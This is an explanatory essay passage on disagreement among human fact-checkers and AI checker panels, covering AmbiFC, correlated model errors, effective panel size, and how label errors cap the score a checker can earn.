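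### AmbiFC, one dataset under both views

AmbiFC is a fact-checking dataset that largely the same team analyzed twice, first resolving disagreements into single labels and later keeping them. In *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021) describe building it from yes-or-no questions that people had typed into a search engine. Crowd workers turned these into nearly 11,000 claims, keeping as many of the original words as possible. For example, "Is sweet Italian sausage the same as mild?" became "Sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild."

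Other crowd workers compared each claim with a Wikipedia article, which they read in passages of fewer than 20 sentences. They highlighted any sentence that would persuade them either way, and decided whether the passage as a whole supported the claim, refuted it or was neutral. Two people read every passage, and three more read it if the first two found any evidence.

Everyone judged the same text and was told not to use outside knowledge, so different sources or dates could not explain a disagreement. The remaining causes are mistakes, unclear claims, and different standards for how much a passage must contain to support a claim. For example, according to the article on Italian sausage, the sweet kind differs from the mild kind because it has added sweet basil. A shopper worried about spiciness might conclude that the two are the same, while a cook might conclude that they are different.

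The raters were unanimous on 63,201 passages. They split between "supported" and "neutral" on 20,366, between "refuted" and "neutral" on 10,778, and between "supported" and "refuted" on 6,248. A passage that received all three labels may appear in more than one of these counts, so the share with any disagreement is between 24 and 37 percent. Most splits were over whether the passage settled the claim. Fleiss' kappa was 0.36, close to the 0.38 for Allen's professional fact-checkers, although the tasks and scales were different.

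By a rough estimate, careless work explains only some of these splits. Thorne and colleagues reviewed about 12,500 judgments and found that 3.2 percent broke the guidelines, not counting judgments they merely disagreed with. If such errors occur independently, all five raters of a passage will avoid them 85 percent of the time (0.968⁵). Careless errors could then split the raters on at most 15 percent of passages, well below the 24 percent or more that did split.

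The real number of mistakes was probably higher. Someone could follow the guidelines and still misunderstand a passage, and the median time spent on a paragraph was only 23 seconds. Agreement was higher on article introductions, with a kappa of 0.52, than on later sections, where relevant facts were sparser and presumably easier to miss.

But even careful readers could not have reached a single verdict on many claims. For about 15 percent, at least one passage supported the claim and another refuted it, often because the answer depended on the place or time. For example, the claim that the legal drinking age is 18 is true in Britain but false in the United States.

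In 2021, the team resolved the disagreements with MACE, a statistical method that estimates each rater's reliability and infers the most likely label. They also discarded the most uncertain 5 percent of labels. In *AmbiFC* (2024), Glockner and colleagues instead trained models to predict the distribution of the raters' labels. Staliūnaitė and Vlachos report that Glockner and colleagues also found agreement to be significantly correlated with several kinds of inference that a reader has to make, and illustrate these with claims from the dataset.

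| Feature | Claim | What the rater has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | The king of Cambodia does have power | Does influence count, if the constitution gives the king no political power? |
| Underspecification | You can get held back in 7th grade | In which country? |
| Presupposition | There is such a thing as a bladder transplant | Are transplants in dogs and experiments on humans enough? |
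| Implicature | There is such a thing as overdrinking water | Does evidence about marathon runners apply more widely? |
| Probabilistic enrichment | Something has been to the bottom of the ocean | Does a dive to the bottom of the Challenger Deep count? |

More context does not always make a claim clear. *The Case for Claim Difficulty Assessment in Automatic Fact Checking* describes a claim that was still ambiguous after readers learned it was about Florida, because it could refer to any of several cities there.

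### Does rewording end the disagreement?

Ambiguous language can correlate with disagreement without causing it, so rewording the claims is a more direct test. For *DIS2DIS*, Staliūnaitė and Vlachos mostly selected the AmbiFC claims with the most evenly divided labels. One person labeled a claim and revised it so that the evidence clearly supported it. A second person then judged the revision and, if necessary, revised it again. This continued until someone accepted the claim as supported or three revisions had failed.

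About half the claims needed only one edit to reach agreement. The others took more rounds, and some never reached it. Since one new reader's approval counted as agreement, a larger panel might have accepted fewer of the revisions.

A revision can also end a disagreement by changing the subject. One of the AmbiFC claims is that no one died in the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, and its evidence mentions 145 deaths in a blizzard caused by the same weather system. "The blizzard killed 145 people" is easy to verify but doesn't address whether anyone died on the bridge. In a separate evaluation of 50 claims, crowd workers judged 82 percent of the human revisions to be good disambiguations of the originals.

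*Is the Top Still Spinning?* (Subbiah, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on summaries of amateur writers' short stories. In one story, strange figures take someone away, and the summary calls them aliens. Many readers find that a fair inference, while others object that the story never identifies the figures. The researchers had a language model rewrite claims like this to stay closer to the text, then asked three people whether each claim was faithful to the story. All three agreed on 36 percent of the original claims and 57 percent of the rewritten ones.

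The rewriting cut the share of claims without a unanimous answer by about a third, from 64 to 43 percent. But clearer wording may not explain the whole improvement, because the model also had instructions to correct unfaithful details. The share of claims that a majority considered faithful rose from 20 to 89 percent, and people may find it easier to agree about a claim that is plainly correct.

In another experiment, Subbiah and colleagues used a model to make clear claims ambiguous and ambiguous claims clear. All three raters agreed on 27 percent of the ambiguous versions and 56 percent of the clear ones. They attribute much of the remaining disagreement about the clear claims to rater error. The results therefore support part of each view, since ambiguity causes more disagreement but raters still make many mistakes when claims are clear.

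### Compound statements, predictions and causal claims

The most influential criticism of fact-checkers' methods concerns claims that do not have one simple answer. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) objected that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as one fact, and rate predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the predicted events have happened. They argued that both practices assume facts are unambiguous. A fact-checker who believes that facts are unambiguous will see a politician's different interpretation of them as a lie.

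How fact-checkers can resolve a disagreement depends on the kind of claim. Suppose a politician makes a statement with three parts, two of them true. One fact-checker might rate it Mostly True, while another might rate it False because of the third part. If they agree about the facts, they can resolve the difference by rating each part separately. A prediction is harder because the evidence that would settle it doesn't exist yet. Two fact-checkers can read the same forecasts and reasonably disagree until the predicted date arrives. Causal claims, such as one about the effects of a mayor's policies, can also lack decisive evidence, and waiting may not produce it.

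The criticism seems strongest for predictions. Nieminen and Sankari found that 11 percent of PolitiFact's checks covered uncheckable claims, including predictions, which suggests that the criticism applies to a small but not trivial share of the work.

Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad (2024) take Uscinski's earlier argument further in *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation*. They point out that fact-checkers often disagree and warn researchers not to treat a fact-check as synonymous with the truth. That is fair, but their argument that nobody would believe unambiguously false claims is less convincing. People who have not seen the evidence, or who stopped reading too soon, can easily believe such a claim, for example that album certifications stop at Platinum.

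Lucas Graves, a journalism scholar who observed American fact-checkers at work, gives a more sympathetic account in *Anatomy of a Fact Check* (2017). Fact-checkers choose claims they think they can check, ask the speaker for evidence, trace the claim to its origin, consult experts and official data, and publish their reasoning and sources. On this account, they can accept that facts need interpretation. They argue for a verdict, and readers can inspect the argument. Before PolitiFact's editors vote on each rating, they ask whether the statement can be read another way and how the site has treated similar ones.

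Graves answers the charge of naivety better than the problem of disagreement. Two outlets can each follow a careful procedure and reach different but defensible verdicts. Precedents may even help to sustain the disagreement, because each outlet becomes consistent with its own earlier ratings. In the pay-raise case, both outlets explained their ratings, and a reader of both articles could see that the outlets agreed about salaries. A test for AI checkers that records only "False" or "Mostly False" leaves out those explanations.

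### How much of the disagreement is error

Both parts of premise 2 are true. Some labels are wrong, such as the corrections that made Platinum the highest award. Others are only one of several correct answers, because the claim leaves out a country or uses a word like "power" that readers can take in two ways.

Nobody can yet reliably measure how much disagreement comes from wording and how much from error. A single edit to the wording settled about half of the disputed AmbiFC claims, and rewording removed about a third of the disagreement about story summaries. Wording clearly matters a great deal, but both figures come from claims that there was already reason to think were ambiguous. The disagreement that remained after rewording may not all be error, since fact-checkers could have been applying different thresholds.

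We don't know what share of disagreements between professional fact-checkers come from mistakes they would correct if asked to reconsider. Lee and colleagues sorted differences between published ratings by cause, but they had no category for mistakes, and they compared the articles without asking the writers to reconsider. Allen and colleagues thought their freelancers had reasoned disagreements, but they did not count how many would have remained after a second review.

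A better study would have fact-checkers rate the same claims and then share their evidence but not their verdicts, so that nobody changes a rating just to agree with a colleague. Their changes would give an estimate of how much disagreement came from mistakes and missing evidence together, and their notes could help separate the two. The researchers could then reword the claims still in dispute, introduce a common rule for the labels, and count how many disagreements each step removed. Until someone does this, it would be wrong to treat all or none of the disagreement among professionals as error.

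## Whether agreement is evidence of accuracy

Two fact-checkers who reach the same verdict may both be right, or they may have made the same mistake. In 2015, two researchers argued in the journal *Critical Review* about which of these explains agreement among American fact-checkers.

Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, was answering Uscinski and Butler's critique of fact-checkers' methods, and presented a study that found "a high level of consistency" in fact-checking. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, took this as an attempt to infer that fact-checks are accurate because they agree. The argument that Uscinski attributes to Amazeen is roughly:

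1. Fact-checkers at different organizations nearly always reach the same verdict on the same claim.
2. They would rarely do so unless the evidence led each of them to the correct verdict.
3. So their verdicts are mostly accurate.

Uscinski's objection is to the second premise:

1. Fact-checkers who share a political bias would also reach the same verdicts, including the same wrong ones.
2. So a high rate of agreement is what we should expect from shared bias as well as from accuracy.
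3. So the agreement does not favor one explanation over the other.

Uscinski is right that shared bias could produce the agreement, but the claim that it explains the agreement "as easily" as accuracy does needs its own evidence. If shared politics caused most of the agreement, fact-checkers should agree most about politically charged subjects. Yet Marietta and colleagues found substantial differences on such subjects, and Allen's freelancers agreed less about political articles than about others. This is weak evidence against Uscinski's claim, since political claims may be harder to judge.

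A better test would use fact-checkers with opposing politics. If conservatives and liberals who worked separately agreed about political claims as often as liberals agree with one another, shared politics could not explain the agreement. But they might still have relied on the same faulty government statistic. To rule that out, researchers would need to use claims whose answers they already knew, count the mistakes, and check whether different fact-checkers made the same ones. Even specialists may not score well on such a test. When Huang and colleagues tested domain experts on planted claims, the experts got only 60.8 percent right.

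### From agreement to accuracy

Amazeen's inference works under certain conditions, which a little algebra makes clear. Suppose two raters judge true/false claims that each have one correct verdict. Each rater is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, so a mistake by one does not make a mistake by the other any more likely. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

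If both are 90 percent accurate, they agree on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82 percent of claims. To go from agreement back to accuracy, solve for a:

a = (1 ± √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

For 82 percent agreement, this gives an accuracy of 0.9 or 0.1. Two raters who are each right one time in ten agree as often as two who are each right nine times in ten, so the inference also requires assuming that both are better than chance. With that assumption, the lowest agreement rate in the American Press Institute's figures for campaign ads, 95 percent, would imply an accuracy of about 97 percent. All three outlets checked 23 of the claims and agreed on every one, which would imply perfect accuracy on those.

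Allen's fact-checkers had four labels to choose from, so two wrong verdicts could differ. The average pair agreed on 63.3 percent of articles. If their errors were independent, each fact-checker was right about 76 to 79 percent of the time, depending on how often two wrong verdicts matched. This estimate also assumes that every article had one correct label, which is doubtful.

### When raters make the same mistakes

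Correlated errors are mistakes that two raters make on the same items more often than independence would predict. Let r be the correlation between two equally accurate raters' errors, with 0 for independent errors and 1 for raters who make all the same mistakes. The formula becomes

agreement = 1 − 2a(1 − a)(1 − r)

When r is 1, the last term disappears and the raters agree 100 percent of the time, however accurate or inaccurate they are. Smaller correlations also matter. The same 82 percent agreement is compatible with very different accuracies:

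| Correlation between errors | Accuracy implied by 82% agreement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.20 | 87% |
| 0.40 | 82% |
| 0.56 | 71% |
| 0.64 | 50% |

In the last row, the raters are no better than a coin toss. Nothing in the agreement rate itself shows which row applies.

The cause need not be political. Two raters who call every claim false without reading it also share all their mistakes.

Disagreement between raters is more informative about their accuracy than agreement is. When two raters differ on a true/false claim with one correct verdict, exactly one of them is wrong, so raters who disagree on 18 percent of claims must have an average error rate of at least 9 percent. Agreement does not guarantee any useful level of accuracy, because both raters could be wrong about every claim they agree on.

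Agreement between two raters on a particular claim is some evidence that their verdict is correct if both are already known to be fairly accurate. Suppose each is right 90 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, a verdict they share is right 98.8 percent of the time. With an error correlation of 0.56, that falls to 93.4 percent. With fully shared errors it is 90 percent, so the second opinion adds nothing.

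### Estimating error rates without an answer key

The agreement rate between two raters isn't enough to determine how accurate each one is. If they agree on 82 percent of claims, one could always be right and the other right 82 percent of the time, but other pairs of accuracies would fit too. A third rater makes it possible to calculate each rater's accuracy without knowing the right answer to any claim, provided that their errors are independent, each is better than chance, and each is as accurate on true claims as on false ones. For example, if Ann and Ben agree on 86 percent of claims, Ann and Cal on 77 percent, and Ben and Cal on 74 percent, the only accuracies that fit are 95 percent for Ann, 90 percent for Ben and 80 percent for Cal.

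In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a general method for estimating raters' error rates in this way. It works with more raters and more labels, and it gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often they choose each label for each correct label. A cautious fact-checker might call many true claims false but almost no false claims true. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the two calculations that the method alternates between, which are steps 2 and 3 here:

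1. Guess the correct label for each claim, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as the answer key, and estimate each rater's confusion matrix and how common each label is.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability of each label for each claim, so that reliable raters count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

In step 3, the method can overrule a majority. Suppose a rater who is 95 percent accurate says "true" and two who are 70 percent accurate say "false". If both labels are equally common, "true" has a weight of 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0855 and "false" has a weight of 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0245. The probability that the claim is true is therefore 78 percent.

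Multiplying these numbers is valid only if the raters' errors are independent given the correct label. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies the method to AI checkers and states this assumption. The method has the same mirror-image problem as the two-rater formula, so the paper uses the majority vote to decide which label to give each of the two estimated groups of items.

If the assumption is false, the results can be badly wrong. Suppose the two 70 percent raters always give the same verdict, perhaps because one copies the other. They agree on every claim, and the 95 percent rater agrees with them on 68 percent. The estimates that best fit this pattern give these two raters perfect accuracy and the 95 percent rater 68 percent. Collecting more claims would not help, because these wrong estimates fit the verdicts exactly.

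In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found a milder failure with nine AI checkers whose errors were correlated. On one dataset, the Dawid-Skene labels were right 70.7 percent of the time, compared with 72.0 percent for a simple majority vote. On another, they were slightly better than the vote (89.5 against 88.7 percent), and on two more there was almost no difference.

### How often AI models share mistakes

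Developers often cite agreement among AI checkers as reassurance. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged the same 238 samples and all agreed on 95.0 percent, which the paper presents as "demonstrating robustness" of its AI judge. Switching to one of the other models would therefore have changed few verdicts. If the models' errors were independent, this level of agreement would also show that each model was at least 97 percent accurate, so it is important to know how often different models make the same mistakes.

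In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They compared every pair of models on each of two public leaderboards. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, the wrong answers matched 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if the models had picked among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

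Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more wrong answers. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after accounting for company and architecture. A model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong.

Random guessing is too low a baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two students who had never met would probably choose the same wrong answer more than a third of the time when both were wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for this. But the cause of the agreement makes little difference to someone relying on a vote, since a tempting wrong answer can still win a majority.

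*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar models' mistakes are, using a measure like kappa. Its chance level is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, and it uses the probability each model assigns to each option, not only its final answer. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its group. On both benchmarks, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly greater on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to be the main reason for this trend.

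Both studies also found that shared mistakes distort an AI checker's verdicts. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, models weaker than that one looked better than they were, because a wrong answer counted as correct if the key had the same one. Stronger models looked worse than they were, because they lost credit wherever they were right and the key was wrong.

Goel and colleagues had nine AI checkers grade written answers without an answer key, and the checkers gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. The correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84, and was between 0.35 and 0.65 after they controlled for the graded model's accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71 percent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, compared with 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model did better on multiple-choice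 versions of the questions, scoring 51 percent to the smaller Qwen model's 41 percent.

### What a panel's vote is worth

A panel of AI checkers is supposed to reduce mistakes by letting its members outvote one another's errors. To measure how well this can work, researchers borrow a formula from survey sampling. If n checkers have an average error correlation of r, the number of effective votes is

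n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

A panel's effective size is the number of independent checkers whose average error rate would vary as much by chance as the panel's does. If r is the correlation between checkers' errors, nine checkers count as nine independent ones when r is 0, but as only 2.2 when r is 0.39. Adding more checkers with that same correlation could not raise the effective size above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

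Kohli measured an error correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families. For each of 1,000 items, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the answer key was the majority vote of 100 people. The panel of models was right on 72.0 percent of items, while a simulation with independent errors predicted about 94 percent. The best single model scored 71.8 percent. On two other sets of items, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

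*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested several panels at choosing the better of two responses. Three frontier models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each 91 to 93 percent accurate, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. *SynthAVE* (2026) studied labels for online shopping products using 21 combinations of models and prompts.

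| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: 5 small open-weight models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: 3 frontier models | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: 6 frontier and 5 open-weight models | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| *SynthAVE*: 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |

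A panel with more effective votes is not always more accurate. On the same 400 pairs of responses, the majority vote of the three frontier models was right 93.3 percent of the time, while the mixed panel, with almost three times as many effective votes, was right 91.5 percent of the time. The mixed panel's weaker members made different mistakes, but also more of them. On a safety dataset, where the frontier models were much less accurate, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3 percent against 68.0 percent. Correlated panels can still be useful, and the one in *SynthAVE* outperformed every individual member.

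Choosing models from different companies has limited benefit. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. But each of Kohli's three most similar pairs combined models from different families, and keeping only the best model from each family reduced the effective votes from 2.2 to 1.9. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

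Unanimous verdicts are also less reliable than they look. Kohli's nine models all gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9.1 percent of those answers were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02 percent would have been wrong. Treating votes as independent can also mislead researchers who compare two systems. In one set of simulated comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, a test that did this found a significant difference 79 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for a test that counted each pair of responses once.

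Human panels also share mistakes, though perhaps fewer. Kohli estimates that ten people provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the same material. This estimate is probably too high, because Kohli drew ten labels at random for each item, which breaks up any habits that particular people share across items, and because the answer key was a majority vote of the human raters.

### Shared mistakes or wrong labels

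Researchers cannot measure error correlation from votes alone. They need reference labels to identify the errors, and if a label is wrong, every checker that judges the item correctly will appear to have made the same mistake.

Wrong labels can make accurate checkers' errors look strongly correlated even when they are independent. Suppose several checkers are each right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, on a two-option test where 5 percent of the labels are wrong at random. Their measured accuracy would be about 92 percent and their measured error correlation about 0.59. Hossain and colleagues report 92 percent and 0.56 for their three frontier models.

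The resemblance does not prove that wrong labels are the cause. When Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10 percent of the labels at random, the correlation for their ten open-weight checkers rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But those checkers were only about 63 percent accurate, so a few wrong labels made little difference among their many real errors. The researchers also warn that systematic bias in the labels could distort their estimates. To find out how much of the frontier models' correlation is real, someone would have to re-examine the items on which all three rejected the label.

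Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels, about 100 in their experiments, to estimate each checker's accuracy and find the mistakes that checkers share. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) also uses a limited number of labeled items, whereas Dawid and Skene relied on disagreement alone. Agreement among AI checkers can therefore reduce the number of human labels that developers need, but they still need some, and those labels have to be correct.

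## How rater disagreement limits the score a checker can earn

Many researchers believe that a model cannot agree with human raters more often than the raters agree with one another. On this view, if two fact-checkers agree on 82 percent of claims, no AI checker can score above 82 percent against either of them. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found this belief in widely cited papers, university lectures and slides by well-known textbook authors. The belief helped lead one team to build a new test of word similarity in 2015, because models had already reached the supposed ceiling on older tests.

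A system can agree with human raters more than the raters agree with each other. Richie and colleagues cite 20 systems, from six papers, that scored above human agreement on tasks such as finding medical terms in clinical notes and detecting deception. To show how this can happen, they simulated two raters sorting items into two classes. Each item had a set probability of being labeled "positive", and each rater independently labeled it at random with that probability. A simple model learned from 1,000 of their labels and then sorted 100 new items. Over 100 runs, the average kappa was 0.16 between the two raters and about 0.35 between the model and a rater.

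The model did better because it always chose the likelier label, while each rater sometimes chose the less likely one. Disagreement between two raters includes the random errors of both, but disagreement between the model and a rater includes only the rater's. The model lost this advantage in some later runs, where the raters used a second piece of information that was unavailable to the model. A checker's score still has a limit, but that limit is higher than the level of human agreement.

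### True-or-false claims with some wrong labels

Suppose that every claim is either true or false, that a share e of the reference labels is wrong, and that the checker is wrong on a share v of the claims. If the two sets of errors are independent, the earlier formula for agreement between two raters applies, with the labels in place of one rater and the checker in place of the other:

expected score = (1 − v)(1 − e) + ve

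If a fraction e of the labels is wrong, a perfect checker can expect to score 1 − e, which is the ceiling. With 10 percent of the labels wrong, the ceiling is 90 percent. A checker that is 95 percent accurate then scores 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86 percent, and one that is 90 percent accurate scores 82 percent.

Wrong labels also shrink the measured gap between two checkers' scores to 1 − 2e times the true gap, where e is the fraction of labels that are wrong. A true gap of five points shrinks to four when 10 percent of the labels are wrong, and to two and a half when 25 percent are wrong.

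The 82 percent is also the rate at which two raters of 90 percent accuracy agree with each other, so a checker that is as accurate as the raters scores the same as human agreement. A checker that scores 86 percent is more accurate than the raters, as long as its errors are independent of theirs. The gap between human agreement and the ceiling is largest, at 12.5 points, when the raters are 75 percent accurate.

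Independent label errors make checkers harder to compare, but they don't change which one has the higher expected score. Testing on more claims can make up for the smaller gaps. To detect the same true difference between two checkers, researchers need about 1.6 times as many claims when 10 percent of the labels are wrong, and four times as many when 25 percent are. If they know the labels' error rate, they can also work backwards from the score:

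accuracy = (score − e) / (1 − 2e)

A score of 86 percent implies that the checker's accuracy is 0.76 / 0.80, or 95 percent. Contrary to premise 3, we can therefore use labels that are 90 percent accurate to show that a checker is more accurate than the labels, but only if the errors are independent.

In *TamilEOT*, Santhoshkumar (2026) estimates such a ceiling for models that judge whether a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking. An AI model labeled the recordings, and a person listened to 197 of them without seeing the labels. From this check, Santhoshkumar estimated that 97.1 percent of the test labels were correct, and warned that a score much higher than that "would mean agreeing with labeller error". The best model scored 86.13 percent. If its errors were independent of the labeling errors, its true accuracy was about 88.4 percent, so wrong labels explain only about two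 of the roughly 14 points it lost.

### When the checker repeats the labels' mistakes

A checker gets credit for a mistake if the label contains the same one. With 10 percent of the labels wrong, the score depends heavily on how far the two sets of mistakes overlap:

| Checker's accuracy | Score with independent errors | Score with the greatest possible overlap | Score with no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
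| 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 95% | 86% | 95% | 85% |
| 90% | 82% | 100% | 80% |
| 80% | 74% | 90% | 70% |

A checker that is 90 percent accurate and makes exactly the same mistakes as the labels scores 100 percent, ten points more than a perfect checker. If it learned to avoid half of those mistakes, its score would fall to 95 percent.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a flawed answer key can reverse a whole ranking of models. Suppose the key for a set of true/false questions is one model's answers, and every model under test is right wherever the key is right and also on some questions where the key is wrong. Those additional correct answers are marked wrong, so better models score lower and the best model comes last.

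Even when the label error rate is known, a checker's true accuracy can be anywhere from that rate below its score to that rate above it. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two checkers that both score 90 percent against labels that are 90 percent accurate. One checker is perfect, while the other is only 80 percent accurate but repeats every mistake in the labels. Testing on more claims doesn't narrow the range. Researchers can narrow it by assuming that the errors are independent, but Resnick and colleagues consider this assumption generally unsafe.

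Overlap is especially likely when the same people label the training data and the test. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification*, a 2024 paper on models that classify recordings of the brain's electrical activity as normal or abnormal, reports a probable case. Earlier studies had found that experts agree on 82 to 88 percent of such recordings, and the researchers had expected this to limit their models' scores, but on one dataset it did not. The researchers attribute this to a single team having labeled that dataset, since a model can learn to reproduce one team's judgment even where other experts would disagree. On a second dataset, where they did expect the limit to apply, scores approached the top of that range. They recommend collecting labels from a more varied group of experts, along with evidence of what later happened to the patients.

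### Ambiguous claims

When a claim is ambiguous, a checker can give a defensible verdict that doesn't match the label. The verdicts of Allen's three freelance fact-checkers provide a way to estimate how much this limits a checker's score.

Imagine a checker that always gives the most common verdict of the three, and score it against one of them at random. It always matches on the 49.3 percent of articles where they were unanimous, two times in three on the 42.0 percent where they split two to one, and one time in three on the 8.7 percent where they all differed:

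49.3 + 42.0 × 2/3 + 8.7 × 1/3 = 80.2 percent

The ceiling would then be about 80 percent, well above the 63 percent of articles on which an average pair of fact-checkers agreed. Unlike the earlier calculation, this one doesn't require any label to be wrong.

However, 80 percent is optimistic, because each fact-checker helps choose the verdict that the checker is scored on matching. Suppose fact-checkers in general were evenly divided over an article between "misleading" and "false". No checker could expect to match a new fact-checker more than half the time. But any three fact-checkers would produce a majority, and the same calculation would give an average of 75 percent.

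A stricter method predicts each fact-checker's verdict from the other two alone. With only two verdicts to use, it does no better than copying one of them, so it puts the ceiling at 63 percent. The real ceiling for matching a new fact-checker on these articles is probably between the two figures, and finding it would take a larger panel.

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids the problem by splitting each item's raters into two groups. The researchers calculate the ceiling from one group and score the model against the other. If a model still beats the ceiling by more than the margin of error, they take this as a sign that the ceiling is too low, the test labels leaked to the model, or the two calculations followed different procedures, not that the model is superhuman.

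Using a majority vote as the label can raise the highest score a checker can earn without making the claims any clearer. Suppose 60 percent of raters would call each item positive. A checker that labels every item positive matches a random rater 60 percent of the time, but its score against the majority of a large panel approaches 100 percent. When several verdicts are legitimate, Resnick and colleagues therefore recommend scoring the checker against each rater separately and averaging the results. When each claim has one correct answer, a vote may remove raters' mistakes. But Resnick and colleagues show that no fixed panel size guarantees the score a checker would earn against the correct answers, and that a vote of three raters can rank two checkers in the wrong order when a single rater would have ranked them correctly.

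### Graded ratings and crowds of laypeople

For graded ratings, the ceiling is a correlation. Assume each fact-checker's rating of an article is a part that all fact-checkers share plus a personal error, and that these errors are independent and equally large on average. The correlation between two fact-checkers' ratings is then the fraction of the variation in those ratings that comes from the shared part. In Allen's study, this correlation was 0.62.

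A perfect checker would report the shared part of the ratings with no error of its own. Its correlation with one fact-checker would be the square root of 0.62, or 0.79. This is higher than the 0.62 correlation between two fact-checkers because only the fact-checker's rating would contain a personal error.

Averaging several fact-checkers cancels some of their errors and raises the ceiling further. The Spearman-Brown formula, a standard tool in psychological testing, gives the reliability of an average of k raters:

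reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For three fact-checkers with r = 0.62, the reliability of their average is 1.86 / 2.24 = 0.83. The ceiling on a checker's correlation with that average is the square root of 0.83, or 0.91.

| Articles | Correlation between two fact-checkers | Ceiling against one | Ceiling against the average of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 207 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| 109 political | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
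| 98 other | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.93 |

These ceilings explain how a crowd of online raters could agree with the average of three fact-checkers more closely than the fact-checkers agreed with each other. Allen and colleagues also recruited 1,128 Americans online, who saw only an article's headline and opening sentence and spent an average of 36 seconds on each. The researchers averaged the ratings of politically balanced crowds and compared them with the fact-checkers' average. When people could also see who had published the article, a crowd of 22 reached a correlation of 0.66, significantly higher than the 0.62 between the fact-checkers, who had read and researched the full articles.

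A checker's score can exceed the level of agreement between human raters because the checker is compared with the average of 22 people's ratings. Averaging removes much of the error in the individual ratings, and the ceiling on the checker's score here is 0.91.

The crowd comes close to matching a single fact-checker but probably falls a little short, even though its correlation of 0.66 is higher than the 0.62 between fact-checkers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because 0.66 is the crowd's correlation with the average of three fact-checkers, while 0.62 is the correlation between individual fact-checkers. By the same formulas, one fact-checker should correlate with the average of three others at about 0.72, and the crowd should correlate with a single fact-checker at only about 0.57.

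Sanderson and Tucker (2021), in *A Modest Ox*, describe a rival study in which crowds did worse. Professionals and ordinary Americans judged 135 popular articles from low-quality news sites within three days of publication. A single professional matched the other professionals' most common verdict 72.8 percent of the time. Simple crowd votes stayed below 63 percent, or reached 64 percent when limited to people who knew a lot about politics. The best machine-learning method for combining the crowd's answers reached 68 percent, compared with 69.4 percent for a professional on the same articles. Sanderson and Tucker suggest that their articles may have been harder to judge because they were newer and came only from unreliable sites. Their crowd also read whole articles, not just headlines.

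Allen's second panel can be used to test whether the raters' errors are independent, as the formulas assume. The four journalists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.67 with one another, so the formulas predict a correlation of about 0.86 between the journalists' average ratings and the freelancers'. The actual correlation was 0.81. Each panel may have had some habits that the other lacked. If so, a checker that captured only what all fact-checkers share would score slightly below 0.91. The formulas also cannot detect a bias common to every fact-checker, because they count it as part of what fact-checkers share.

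Allen's crowds did worse on articles that divided the fact-checkers. A crowd of 26 identified whether the fact-checkers' most common verdict was "true" with 82.6 percent accuracy when the fact-checkers were unanimous, and 74.2 percent when they were not. The divisive articles may have been harder to judge, but their labels were also less stable, because a different set of three fact-checkers might have reached another majority.

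### Correcting the scores that a checker gives

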